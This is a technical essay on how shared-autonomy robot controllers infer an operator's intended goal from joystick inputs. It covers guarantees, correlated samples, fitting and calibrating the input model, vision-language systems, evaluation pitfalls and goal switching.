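A designer can speed up learning by moving the objects, because the rate of learning depends on where the goals are relative to the robot's hand. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* contains a theorem about when a layout is good enough. The theorem uses the margin, the log-odds of the true goal over a rival at the end of a stretch of steering. The controller ranks the true goal first when the margin over every rival is positive.

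Errors at the joystick push the hand off course and so make the margin uncertain. The theorem treats each margin as a Gaussian variable, with mean $m_g$ and variance $v_g$ for rival $g$. If the designer will accept an overall failure probability $\alpha$ and there are $n$ candidate goals, each of the $n-1$ rivals gets an equal share of it. The slack for a rival is

$$
s_g = m_g - z\,\sqrt{v_g}, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\right)
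$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the slack is positive for every rival, the controller ranks the true goal first with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The requirement gets stricter as objects are added. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the mean margin has to exceed 1.64 standard deviations when there are two objects and 2.45 when there are eight.

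For the cup, the bottle and the plate, $z$ is 1.96. Under the Gaussian noise that matches β = 2, each input adds 0.59 to the mean of the cup's margin over the bottle and 1.17 to the variance of that margin. The gain is 0.59 rather than 0.41 because Gaussian errors cancel, which leaves the average push on target at full strength. The slack turns positive at the fourteenth input. After seven inputs it is −1.5, but the cup would be ahead of the bottle about 92% of the time. When the slack is negative, the theorem's guarantee does not apply, but the inference may still work.

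The theorem assumes that the hand's final position follows a Gaussian distribution and that the margin changes almost linearly with small shifts in that position. The linear approximation is nearly exact for distant objects and gets worse as the hand approaches them. The theorem also requires a fixed goal, a complete list of candidates, equal priors, and an operator who, on average, pushes straight toward the goal.

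To find good layouts, the researchers ran a search that maximised the smallest slack over every pairing of a true goal with a rival. They tried it on six simulated tabletop scenes, with a software operator whose pushes had Gaussian errors. For each scene, they compared the best layout from the search with the average of 30 random ones:

| Scene | Objects | Slack of optimised layout | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, optimised |
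|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple breakfast | 2 | 8.03 | 92% | 100% |
| Desk | 3 | 4.68 | 91% | 100% |
| Breakfast | 3 | 5.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 6.07 | 93% | 100% |
| Meal assembly | 5 | 1.74 | 88% | 100% |
| Clutter | 8 | −0.99 | 25% | 54% |

In the five scenes with positive slack, accuracy in the optimised layout was 100%, which agrees with the theorem, but random layouts already did well in those scenes, so there was little room for improvement. With eight objects, the search found no layout with positive slack, and accuracy rose only from 25% to 54%. The objects had to stay at least 12 centimetres apart within a limited area, and the search could not separate all eight well enough.

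These figures come from the paper's results table, but the paper's text contradicts them. In the text, the accuracy for eight objects is 67% in random layouts and 97% in the optimised one. The controller is also faster in the optimised desk scene according to the text, at 4.1 seconds against 7.2, but slower according to the table, at 9.4 seconds against 6.9. The negative slack is compatible with either set of accuracy figures for eight objects, so it doesn't show which is correct.

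The experiment is a limited test, even on the more favourable figures. Its only operator was software that made the kind of errors the theorem assumes. The simulated controller also scored paths by a ratio that included the hand's rotation, whereas the theorem uses path length plus remaining distance. A random layout is also an easy baseline to beat. The researchers set up real tables with similar items grouped together, as people tend to place them, but they only demonstrated those layouts and did not measure the difference.

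### Counting one push many times

The simulated joystick drew a new error twenty times a second. A person who misjudges a direction usually holds the stick there for a moment before correcting it, so all the samples taken during that moment share one error. If errors persisted for ten samples at a time, the variance of the hand's position in the margin theorem would be about ten times as large, and many layouts would lose their guarantee.

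Counting repeated samples of one input as independent evidence makes the belief too certain. Suppose an operator who wants the cup makes one slip towards the bottle and holds it for ten samples. As a single piece of evidence, the slip favours the bottle by 1.8 to 1, but a controller that counts it as ten independent pushes computes odds of 350 to 1. At fifty samples a second, a slip held for a full second would give odds of about five trillion to one. The operator has made only one decision in each case, so sampling faster increases the controller's confidence without giving it more information.

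One remedy is to update less often. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) revises its belief once per window of samples. It uses a model of how movement unfolds over time to calculate the probability of the whole window, given the goal and all earlier observations. A simpler version averages the samples in each window into a single push, so the ten-sample slip counts once, at 1.8 to 1. The controller then can't update its belief until the window ends. Averaging can also mislead it. If the operator changes from 0° to 90° halfway through, the average push points at 45°, toward the bottle.

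A different approach keeps every sample and weakens it, by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$
b_t(g) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t, g)^{\eta}\; b_{t-1}(g)
$$

This multiplies every addition to the log-odds by $\eta$. With $\eta$ = 0.1, ten samples of a held push count as one. In the joystick model, this has the same effect on the comparison between goals as lowering β from 2 to 0.2. Unlike lowering β, it leaves the model unchanged, so the controller can still predict that 41% of the operator's pushes will be on target. But $\eta$ also reduces the weight of independent pushes. If the operator made a new decision at every sample, reaching 19-to-1 odds for the cup over the bottle would take about 70 samples instead of seven. A sensible starting value for $\eta$ is one divided by the number of samples over which errors tend to persist, which depends on the operator and the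 sampling rate.

Many systems smooth the belief instead. Genua and colleagues give the old belief a weight of 0.2 and blend it with the product of the old belief and the new likelihoods. If the software then rescales the result to add up to one, this is equivalent to adding a constant to every likelihood. With the likelihoods of the joystick example, a push at 0° would favour the cup over the plate by 2.1 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1, and over the bottle by 1.4 to 1 instead of 1.8 to 1. Smoothing weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence, which helps limit the effect of wild slips. A held push still counts repeatedly, and ten samples would reach odds of 25 to 1 for the cup over the bottle. In their experiment with six goals, the belief took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90%, and picking up an item took 4.4 seconds. Every condition used smoothing, so its share of the delay is unknown.

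*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* smooths the goal probabilities with a moving average, using a decay rate of 0.85. If that is the weight on the previous average, and the average starts at one third, a run of pushes at 0° would take fourteen inputs to bring the cup to 90%, compared with four without smoothing. A moving average of this kind only delays the false certainty, since a slip that lasts long enough still carries the average almost to one. (Limits on the belief and the gradual forgetting of old evidence, which designers use mainly for operators who change their minds, also restrain it.)

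A more selective input model can avoid the delay when the operator does something new, which is when it matters most. Suppose that each sample has a probability $\rho$ of repeating the one before, and otherwise reflects a fresh decision. The likelihood of a repeated sample is then $\rho + (1-\rho)P(u_t \mid x_t, g)$, which is nearly the same for every goal when $\rho$ is close to one. A sample that differs from the one before can come only from a fresh decision, so it counts in full. At fifty samples a second, $\rho$ = 0.95 means a fresh decision every 0.4 seconds on average. Ten samples of the held slip then give odds of about 2 to 1, and a full second gives 2.8 to 1. The last figure may even be too low, because an operator would probably have corrected a slip after watching the arm move the wrong way for a whole second.

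Some dependence between inputs lasts much longer than a held push. An operator who passes a jug on the right will probably do so again next time, out of habit. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who has walked to work by a slightly longer route four times. Even when the destination is known, the standard Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats past choices as irrelevant once the goal and the state are given. A controller that uses this model to infer goals therefore treats the same habit as new evidence each time it appears.

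Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, such as one that always passes obstacles on the right. Better policies start with higher probabilities, and the person's actions then raise the probabilities of the policies that fit them. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, this method predicted real players far more accurately than the Boltzmann model. It did about as well as a model trained on much more human data, and adapted to a player within a game of less than three minutes. Ghose and colleagues also allow for several ways of reaching each goal, but they give every policy equal weight at each step, so an observed habit doesn't change the weights.

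Laidlaw and Dragan tested prediction and teamwork in a task whose objective was known. A controller using this method to infer a goal would need a separate distribution over policies for each candidate goal, and would have to update them all while the operator steers. Policies learned from unaided operators might also fit poorly once the controller starts to help, because people steer differently when the arm moves partly by itself.

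## Fitting the model to recorded operators and checking its predictions

The joystick examples so far assumed β = 2. The designer of a real controller has to estimate β from recordings of operators, then check whether the resulting probabilities are reliable. Both steps require recordings in which the designer knows the operator's goal.

The designer can get such runs by telling operators which object to grasp and recording their inputs without assistance. People told what to grasp may steer more decisively than people who are still deciding, so these recordings may make operators look steadier than they are. The designer can instead let operators choose and label each run afterwards with the object they grasped. That method loses the failed runs, which probably contain many of the poor inputs the model has to allow for.

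### Estimating β

Maximum likelihood chooses the β that makes the recorded inputs most probable. If $g$ is the known goal of each run, the designer looks for the β that maximises

$$
\ell(\beta) = \sum_{t} \Big[\, \beta\, V_g(x_t,u_t) - \ln \sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\, V_g(x_t,u')\big) \Big]
$$

The log-likelihood is the sum of the log Boltzmann probabilities of all the recorded inputs. It has a single peak, at the β for which the average value of the recorded inputs equals the average value under the model. For the joystick, the value of an input is the cosine of the angle between the push and the goal. Under the model, the average cosine is 0.45 when β = 1, 0.70 when β = 2 and 0.90 when β = 5, so if an operator's recorded pushes have an average cosine of 0.70, the estimate is β = 2.

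With 95% confidence, a hundred independent pushes from this operator would estimate β to within about 0.5, and twenty pushes to within about 1.1. The pushes have to be separate decisions, not repeated samples of one held push.

The same method works for other parameters, such as the variance of Gaussian noise, which is estimated as the average squared error. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* fitted β together with two weights, 0.7 for errors in direction and 0.3 for errors in strength. It first searched a coarse grid of settings, then used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next setting to try from the results so far.

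Fitting a model gives parameter values even when the model has the wrong form. For the operator whose tremor turns 30% of pushes 45° anticlockwise, maximum likelihood lowers β from 2 to about 1.7, which treats the tremor as general carelessness. The designer can detect the problem by comparing the fitted model with the recorded directions. The model predicts that 22% of pushes will land 45° to each side of the goal, while the recordings show 28% on one side and 17% on the other. A separate slip model would remove this mismatch, but more data would not.

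### One β for everyone or one for each operator

A single β fitted to several operators may fit none of them well. Suppose a designer pools equal numbers of pushes from a steady operator with β = 5 and an unsteady one with β = 1. The best shared value is about 1.9. With that value, the controller computes odds of about 3 to 1 for the cup over the bottle when the steady operator's pushes justify 19 to 1, so its help comes late. It computes about 8 to 1 when the unsteady operator's pushes justify only 3 to 1, so it may help the operator towards the wrong object.

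Separate values avoid this but need enough data from each person. A sensible compromise is to start every new operator at the group's average and move towards their own estimate as they make more pushes. If β varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate from twenty independent pushes should get about three-quarters of the weight.

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, used one β for everyone and left fitting a separate value for each user to future work. They chose β by minimising log-loss on data from a pilot experiment, rather than by maximising the likelihood of the inputs. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the controller gave to the true goal at each moment. It penalises confident mistakes heavily: a probability of 0.9 for the true goal gives a loss of 0.11, while a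 probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

The fitted value was 0.045, which isn't comparable with the joystick's 2 because the values are on a different scale. Counting the same data repeatedly may also have lowered it. Jain and Argall averaged their observations over the last two seconds, so successive observations shared most of their data, but the update multiplied them as if they were independent. This makes the belief overconfident, and minimising log-loss reduces β to compensate. Maximising the probability of the inputs would not, because that criterion doesn't depend on how confident the belief becomes.

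### What Jain and Argall found

Their first study tested how hard goal inference is for people. Twelve novices watched a robot arm replay 30 recorded movements, each made by an expert using a joystick in a scene with two to four possible goals. For each movement, the novices named the object they thought the operator wanted or said they were unsure. The researchers ran four inference methods on the same movements and counted a prediction as confident if the probabilities of the two most likely goals differed by more than 30 percentage points.

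The most successful method combined the hand's distance to each object with a Boltzmann model of the joystick commands. It was confident and correct more of the time than the other methods, and it was correct more often than the people were. The people tended to say they were unsure instead of guessing wrong. Jain and Argall take this as a lesson for assistance, since helping towards the wrong goal is often worse than not helping.

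In the second study, the participants steered the arm themselves. A method that compared the path so far with the shortest path to each goal identified the right goal fastest, but it gave high probabilities to the wrong goal when people changed their minds, which raised its log-loss. The method that used only the current distance to each object was by far the slowest. Combining the joystick model with distance also shortened the assisted trials. But the participants completed all their unassisted trials first, then used distance alone, then the combined method, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

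### Learning the input model from recordings

The Boltzmann model requires the designer to define what makes an input good for a goal. Designers who have enough recordings can learn the relationship between goals and inputs instead.

The designer can train a separate hidden Markov model for each goal, as Aronson and colleagues did with gaze. The cup's model is trained only on runs to the cup. For a joystick, the hidden states could correspond to phases of the movement, such as turning the arm, approaching the object and closing the gripper. Training alternates between estimating which phase produced each input and re-estimating how likely each input is within a phase and how likely each phase is to follow another.

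To find how well the cup's model explains a new run, the controller calculates

$$
a_t(s) = P(u_t \mid s, g) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', g)\; a_{t-1}(s')
$$

Here $a_t(s)$ is the joint probability of all the inputs so far and of being in phase $s$ now, if the goal is $g$. Summing $a_t(s)$ over the phases gives the likelihood of the whole input history. Dividing that sum by the sum at the previous step gives the probability of the newest input given the earlier ones, which is used to update the belief about the goal.

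This approach needs enough runs for every goal. A model of joystick directions also depends on where the cup stood during training. Measuring each push relative to the direction toward the object makes the model easier to reuse, though it may still fail if the new layout requires a different kind of movement.

Another approach is to train a classifier, possibly a neural network, to output a probability for each goal from a stretch of recent inputs. The designer doesn't have to specify phases or values, and the classifier can learn regularities that nobody thought to include, such as an operator turning the wrist before reaching for the plate. But its output is a posterior probability, not a likelihood, so the controller can't simply multiply it into the belief.

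### Turning a classifier's output into evidence

A classifier's output reflects how often each goal occurred in training. Suppose 60% of the training runs went to the cup, 30% to the bottle and 10% to the plate. If the recent inputs contain no information about the goal, a well-trained classifier outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A controller that multiplied its goal probabilities by these numbers would treat an uninformative stretch of steering as 6-to-1 evidence for the cup over the plate. Four such stretches would turn even odds into 1,296 to 1.

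Bayes' rule shows how to remove the training frequencies. If $h$ is the recent history of inputs,

$$
P(h \mid g) \propto \frac{P_{\text{train}}(g \mid h)}{P_{\text{train}}(g)}
$$

The numerator is the classifier's output and the denominator is the goal's share of the training runs. Suppose the output is 0.50 for the cup, 0.25 for the bottle and 0.25 for the plate. Dividing by the training shares gives 0.83, 0.83 and 2.5. The inputs are therefore three times as likely if the goal is the plate as if it is either of the others, even though the cup had the highest output. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.2 for the cup, 0.2 for the bottle and 0.6 for the plate.

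The division works only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated and operators steer towards each goal as they did in training. It is also more complicated if the classifier receives the hand's position. A hand close to the cup is there largely because of earlier pushes, which are already included in the belief. To isolate the new evidence, the controller would have to divide by each goal's probability given that position instead of by the goal's overall share.

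Overlapping histories cause a similar problem. If a classifier runs fifty times a second on the last two seconds of inputs, each sample appears in a hundred successive histories. A controller that treats every output as new evidence then counts each sample up to a hundred times, which creates the same false certainty as a held push.

The simplest remedy is to use windows that don't overlap, although inputs in neighbouring windows can still depend on each other. The designer can instead train the classifier on everything since the start of the run. Its latest output then replaces the previous belief instead of multiplying it, and the controller corrects for the training frequencies only once.

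### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text and images, that can answer questions about pictures. It can interpret an operator's movements without training on recordings of that task. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way for a robot with two arms on a wheeled base.

The model first lists plausible actions from the scene, such as picking up a jar or going to a door. In a second query, it infers which of these actions the operator intends from a series of camera images and the recorded positions of the base and gripper. The software marks the objects in the images and draws an arrow to show how the gripper has moved.

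The system runs several copies of this query in parallel while the operator keeps steering. If enough answers agree on an action, the system proposes it aloud, and the operator accepts or rejects it with a key press. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the action with one of eight programmed skills.

In the user study, 13 people attempted three multi-step tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of cases with the language-model system and 76.4% when they steered alone. The success rate was 45.0% with a version of Jain and Argall's Bayesian method and 40.3% with a method that chose the closest object. Both of these simpler methods received the type of action from the language model and only had to choose the object. The average completion time was 218.5 seconds with the language-model system and 256.0 seconds when people steered alone.

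These results don't show that Bayesian updating works badly. The Bayesian method in the user study used only the distance from the gripper to each object. A version that also modelled the joystick did about equally well on average in the researchers' offline tests, but neither version had a common-sense prior. When someone carried pasta past a box of sweetener, for example, a distance-based method could choose the box over the pan because the gripper had moved closer to it. A Bayesian controller could avoid that mistake with a prior that gives a very low probability to pouring pasta into a sweetener box.

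Liu and colleagues also tested offline how much history the system needed, varying it from 4 to 140 time steps. Accuracy improved with longer histories but levelled off after about 100 steps, the length they used with participants. After 40 steps, the system might still withhold a prediction because the gripper could be heading for either of two containers. Removing the agreement check increased the share of wrong predictions at every history length.

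Agreement between answers is a useful filter but not a calibrated probability, because all the answers come from the same model and the same images, and one misleading view could make them all wrong in the same way. The answers are also unsuitable for multiplying together repeatedly, because each already combines common-sense expectations with a history that overlaps the one used for the previous answer. The operator's approval is a further check, but it takes time, and some participants found the system slow to respond.

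### Calibration

When a calibrated controller assigns a probability of 90% to the leading goal, that goal is correct about 90% of the time.

A wrong β can spoil calibration even when the controller ranks the goals correctly. Suppose the true value is 2 and the operator's pushes give odds of 9 to 1 for the cup over the bottle, starting from equal priors. In the joystick model, the log-odds from any series of pushes are proportional to β, so a controller set to β = 5 multiplies them by 2.5. This turns odds of 9 to 1 into $9^{2.5}$, or 243 to 1. The controller then assigns the cup a probability of 99.6%, but the cup is the right goal in only 90% of such cases.

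Log-loss can reveal this error, but accuracy can't, because both values of β put the cup first. For cases like this one, log-loss is 0.33 if the controller assigns the cup 90% and 0.55 if it assigns 99.6%. Assigning 50% to each object would give a log-loss of 0.69, so the overconfidence removes more than half of the improvement from observing the pushes.

To check calibration directly, the designer groups predictions by probability and counts how many in each group were right. If the controller assigned about 99.6% to its prediction on each of 200 separate runs and was right on 180 of them, it is overconfident. The predictions should come from separate runs because successive predictions within a run are closely related.

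In this example, dividing the log-odds by 2.5 corrects the error. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning* used a more flexible correction, isotonic regression, fitted on a separate validation set. It replaces each probability with the success rate observed for similar predictions, without reversing the order of any two predictions. It can fix errors that vary across the probability range, but it needs enough data at each level, including the very high probabilities where mistakes are rare.

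Good calibration across a group can hide poor calibration for individuals. With the shared β of 1.9, the controller's predictions were underconfident for the steady operator and overconfident for the unsteady one, and these errors can partly cancel when the results are pooled. A controller can also be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify the operator's goal. For example, if operators choose the three objects equally often, this is true of a controller that always assigns each object a probability of one third.

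### Accuracy, timing and stability

Measuring accuracy at several points along the path shows how early the controller can identify the goal. The cursor model in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning* identified the correct goal in 74.6% of test cases after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half, and 98.7% after three quarters. The test set contained only movements that were not used for fitting. There were 194 of them, so the 74.6% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

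A controller can't use accuracy reported by share of the path completed to decide when to help, because that share is known only after the run has ended. It needs the accuracy after a given number of seconds or inputs, or at a given level of confidence. Designers should also compare the accuracy with that of a simple guess, such as the nearest object, since some layouts make the goal obvious.

In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) measured the timing and stability of predictions. Their software finds graspable objects with a camera, then adjusts each object's score as the robot's hand moves. They tested it on recordings of one operator who used a joystick to handle tea bags, medicine containers and other small items. Over 20 grasping steps, the first sustained correct prediction came an average of 3.7 seconds after the score updates began. The operator first tried to grasp the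 object an average of 49.6 seconds after that prediction.

The 3.7 seconds exclude the time the software took to find the objects, which averaged 4.9 seconds. The operator also held the arm still for ten seconds before each step so that the object search could settle. The definition also depends on hindsight, because it requires knowing the true goal and the software's later predictions. A controller in use would need a rule based on its current probabilities, such as waiting until one goal reaches 90%, and would sometimes act on the wrong goal.

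Stability is the share of the time after the first confident prediction during which the prediction remains correct. It averaged 96.4%, and the prediction never changed in 14 of the 20 steps. In one step with a tea bag, the software predicted the right target at zero seconds but was then wrong for about a third of the remaining time. The first prediction may have been luck, since the operator had not yet moved. The tea bags were small, similar and close together, which the researchers identify as the hardest case for their software.

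The right object was among the candidates in all 20 steps. That is encouraging, but a system with a true success rate of 86% would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20. Kenny and colleagues report no measure of whether the scores are calibrated.

In an earlier evaluation, *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) compared the software with other methods in 25 simulator trials, in which five people each completed five tasks. The software's median stability across the object-handling tasks ranged from 94% to 100%, compared with 69% to 100% for a method called Trajectron. The researchers set the parameters for the navigation part by hand. A fair test of hand-set parameters requires trials that the designers didn't use for tuning, just as it does when software fits the parameters.

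### Testing on new people

A controller can perform well on new runs from people in its training data and worse on runs from anyone else. Aronson and colleagues' gaze models, for example, were less accurate for people whose recordings the researchers had left out of training. A model may learn one person's habit of approaching the cup from the left, which improves its predictions for that person's other runs but may worsen them for someone else's.

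To measure how well the model predicts the goals of a new operator, the designer can leave out one person at a time. With 12 operators, the designer fits the model to 11, tests it on the twelfth, and repeats this until each operator has been left out once. The spread of the 12 results matters as much as their average, because a good average may include someone for whom the controller is almost always wrong. If each user will record practice runs before using the machine, the designer should also test the model on new runs from people whose earlier runs were used to fit it, since the controller will have data from its users.

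Samples from one run should never appear in both the training and test data. Two samples taken a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a flexible classifier could recognise the run and recall its goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning* describes its 194 test cases as held-out trajectories, not as trajectories from people excluded from training. Its accuracy figures therefore don't establish how well the model would work for a new operator.

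The participants also need to resemble the intended users. Jain and Argall's system and Liu and colleagues' system are both meant to help people with motor impairments, but all the participants in both studies were able-bodied. The intended users may have tremors or fatigue that the recordings don't contain, and they may depend on other devices, such as a sip-and-puff straw.

### Why simulated operators prove little

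Researchers often use simulated operators in place of people because they are inexpensive to use and their goals are known. But the simulation may share the controller's assumptions. If it draws each goal from the controller's prior and each input from the controller's own input model, the belief is perfectly calibrated by construction. When the controller assigns the cup a probability of 90%, the cup is the simulated operator's goal 90% of the time. This holds whether both use β = 2 or β = 5, so the test can't determine which value describes people. It can still expose programming errors and show how fast the inference would be if every assumption held.

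A related problem arises when the simulated operator shares information with the controller's assistance. In one test in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning*, the simulated operator followed a trained expert policy with random noise added to its actions, and the controller helped by blending in actions from the same expert. Together they reached 4.8 targets a minute, compared with 2.4 for the noisy operator alone. The paper presents this as a test of noisy movement, not of uncertain goals. It is reasonable evidence that blending reduces noise, but a person who prefers a different route from the expert's would be harder to help.

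Simulations are more useful when the designer deliberately breaks the controller's assumptions. The designer can add a tremor, make each slip last half a second or place a jug in the way, then measure how much accuracy and calibration worsen. Recordings of real operators are still needed to find out which of these problems occur and how often.

### Training the belief and the assistance together

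Even a belief that passes all these tests may lead to badly timed help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning* reports that a well-calibrated belief, fitted separately from the assistance, sometimes caused the controller to reduce its help in narrow passages where the operator needed more. At other times, the controller helped strongly before the goal was clear. Errors do more harm in some places than in others, and fitting a model only to predict goals does not account for that difference.

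The paper's solution is to train both parts together. A neural network receives the belief and the surroundings and sets how much weight to give the expert's action relative to the operator's input. During training with simulated operators, the results of the task adjust both this network and the parameters of the goal inference. The researchers compared three ways of preparing the belief:

| Preparation of the belief | Success | Completion time | Path efficiency |
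|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to recordings, then frozen | 81.5% | 4.13 s | 0.64 |
| Trained with the assistance from scratch | 90.7% | 3.49 s | 0.71 |
| Fitted to recordings, then trained with the assistance | 94.9% | 3.08 s | 0.77 |

The last row shows the longest of three versions, but even the shortest reached 93.4%. Fitting the model to recordings therefore gave it a useful starting point, but further training with the assistance added more than 13 percentage points.

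In another comparison, the researchers replaced the frozen belief with equal probabilities for every goal, and the average completion time fell to 3.96 seconds. If the conditions were the same, the frozen belief slowed completion even though it was informative. The assistance network also received the operator's input and the positions of the goals, so it could infer something about the goal without the belief. The problem may therefore have been how the network used the frozen probabilities, not how well they predicted the goal.

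Joint training also changes what the probabilities mean, because it rewards the inference both for identifying the right goal and for producing probabilities that lead to better control. For example, it could lower the probability of the true goal in an open space because the operator needs little help there. The fitted β then no longer measures only how closely the operator's inputs follow the goal. A designer who wants to use the probabilities for another purpose, such as deciding when to ask the operator a question, would have to check their calibration again after joint training.

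## Following an operator who changes plan

An operator steers towards the cup for a while, then decides to pick up the plate first. The controller can detect this only from the change in the direction of the pushes. With the bottle left out and the cup and plate starting at equal probabilities, the fixed-goal update adds 2 to the cup's log-odds over the plate for each push at 0°. After 20 pushes the log-odds are 40, or odds of about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Each push at 90° then subtracts 2, so it takes 20 of them to make the goals equally likely again and a 21st to make the plate more likely.

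At two pushes a second, the controller spends ten seconds helping the operator towards an object they no longer want. The delay grows with the number of earlier pushes, so 100 pushes towards the cup would take 101 to overturn. With the bottle back on the list, it becomes the most likely goal at the ninth push towards the plate, because it is in the middle, and the plate doesn't overtake it until the 49th.

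The arithmetic is correct. If the goal were fixed, as Javdani and colleagues assume, 20 old pushes would be exactly as strong evidence of it as 20 new ones.

### Adding a switch probability

The usual remedy is to assume that the operator may change goal between any two inputs, with a small switch probability ε. This gives a hidden Markov model in which the hidden state is the operator's current goal. Before using each new input, the controller moves a little probability from every goal to the others:

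$$
\tilde b_t(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\, b_{t-1}(g) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n-1}\,\big(1 - b_{t-1}(g)\big)
$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidate goals, and a change is equally likely to lead to any of the others. The controller then multiplies by the likelihood and rescales as before:

$$
b_t(g) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t, g)\; \tilde b_t(g)
$$

With ε = 0, this is the fixed-goal update. Jain and Argall's recursive filter also allows for changes of goal between observations. The model covers changes of plan within a task, but not lasting changes in a person's preferences.

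With ε = 0.02, the operator changes plan once every 50 inputs on average. As the operator keeps pushing at 0°, the cup's probability now levels off at 0.997 instead of approaching one. At that level, the evidence from each push restores to the cup the probability that the switch step moves to the plate.

Then the operator turns to the plate. The switch step lowers the cup's probability to 0.977 and raises the plate's to 0.023. A push at 90° multiplies these by 0.055 and 0.405, which gives 0.054 and 0.009, and after rescaling the plate has a probability of 0.15. A second push brings it to 0.59 and a third to 0.91. The fixed-goal update would have taken 22 pushes to reach 0.91.

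The improvement comes from limiting how much earlier inputs can influence the current estimate. After the switch step, no goal can have a probability above 0.98, so the odds in favor of any goal are at most 49 to 1 before each new input, however long the operator has been steering.

The switch step also removes the misplaced belief in the bottle. With all three objects on the list, the plate's probability after the change goes 0.07, 0.34, 0.66, 0.82, and the bottle is never the most probable goal. Real operators would take somewhat longer to follow than these figures suggest, because 23% of their pushes towards the plate land at 45° and don't help distinguish the plate from the cup.

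### The cost of responding quickly

An operator who still wants the cup may give one stray push at 90°. The controller can't yet distinguish this from the start of a new plan, so the cup's probability falls from 0.997 to 0.85. Under the fixed-goal update, the same push after a run of 20 pushes would not have visibly changed the probability.

The fall to 0.85 follows from the assumptions. A change of plan followed by a push on target has a probability of 0.02 × 0.405, or about 0.008. A slip by an operator who hasn't changed plan has a probability of 0.98 × 0.055, or about 0.054. The slip is more likely, but by less than 7 to 1. If the next push returns to 0°, the cup's probability recovers to 0.97.

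Slips like this are common under the input model. When an operator is aiming for the cup, 5.5% of pushes land at 90° and another 2% at 135° or 180°, all of which favour the plate. A controller that helps only when a goal has a probability of at least 0.9 would withdraw its help about once in every 13 pushes, even if the operator never changed their mind.

The choice of ε determines how the controller trades steadiness against speed. For the cup and the plate, after a long run of pushes at 0°, the results are:

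| Switch probability | Cup before the change | Cup after one push at 90° | Pushes until the plate leads | Pushes until the plate reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.85 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1 | 2 |

Making the switch probability ε ten times smaller removes most of the damage from a slip and delays the plate's lead by only one push, because the delay depends on the logarithm of ε. A designer who is unsure what value to use should therefore probably choose a low one, at least where the goals are as easy to tell apart as the cup and the plate.

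Designers can estimate the value from recordings if operators were free to change their minds and somebody labelled the changes. Ten changes in 500 inputs give an estimate of 0.02 per input, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.04, and an error of that size requires less than one extra push. Runs in which the designer told people what to grasp contain no changes, so they would give an estimate of zero.

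The estimate must also fit the sampling rate. If a joystick reports fifty samples a second and the controller applies ε = 0.02 to each, it assumes a new plan every second. The operator only has to rest for one second for the belief in the cup to drop from 0.997 to 0.56. For one change every 30 seconds, ε should be about 0.0007 per sample, and the same rest would lower the belief to about 0.96. (The controller still needs some correction for held pushes, which the switch step doesn't provide.)

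A constant ε is a simplification, because an operator who has just grasped the cup will almost certainly move on to another goal, while one who is halfway there probably won't. Fu and colleagues treat goals as subtasks, such as opening an oven, that change as the work proceeds. In such a model, the chance of a switch can depend on the state of the machine, and some switches can be more likely than others.

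### How people interpret a change of direction

Baker and colleagues used their maze experiments to test whether people watching a moving dot allow for changes of goal. They compared the observers' judgements with four models. The first assumed a fixed goal, the second let the goal change after any move, and the third allowed a stop at a subgoal on the way to a final goal. The fourth was a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move, which is what the second model becomes when the goal can change arbitrarily after every step.

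In the first experiment, people rated the marked goals partway through the dot's path, in 99 clips. In the second, 16 people saw the whole path and rated which goal the dot had "in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The correlations between each model and people's answers were:

| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
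|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Models with changing goals matched people's judgments better than a fixed-goal model, and far better when people judged goals in retrospect. Given the whole path, a fixed-goal model produces the same inference for every point on it. But in the first experiment, the changing-goal model only narrowly outperformed the latest-move rule (p = 0.032).

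That small lead came from a few informative clips. In some of them, the dot went round a wall instead of through a gap in it, which a dot heading for goal B would have taken. After the detour, the dot's next few moves suited A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the earlier route. Under the latest-move rule, the two goals were about equally likely. When the dot then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

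People therefore kept using old evidence until something contradicted it. Baker and colleagues describe the changing-goal model as an adaptive way of forgetting. In the first experiment, the model fitted best with a 0.25 chance of a goal change after each move. In the second, the best value was 0.65, possibly because the question suggested that goals had changed. Neither figure is a guide to ε for a joystick, because both describe what observers expect of a dot that nobody was steering.

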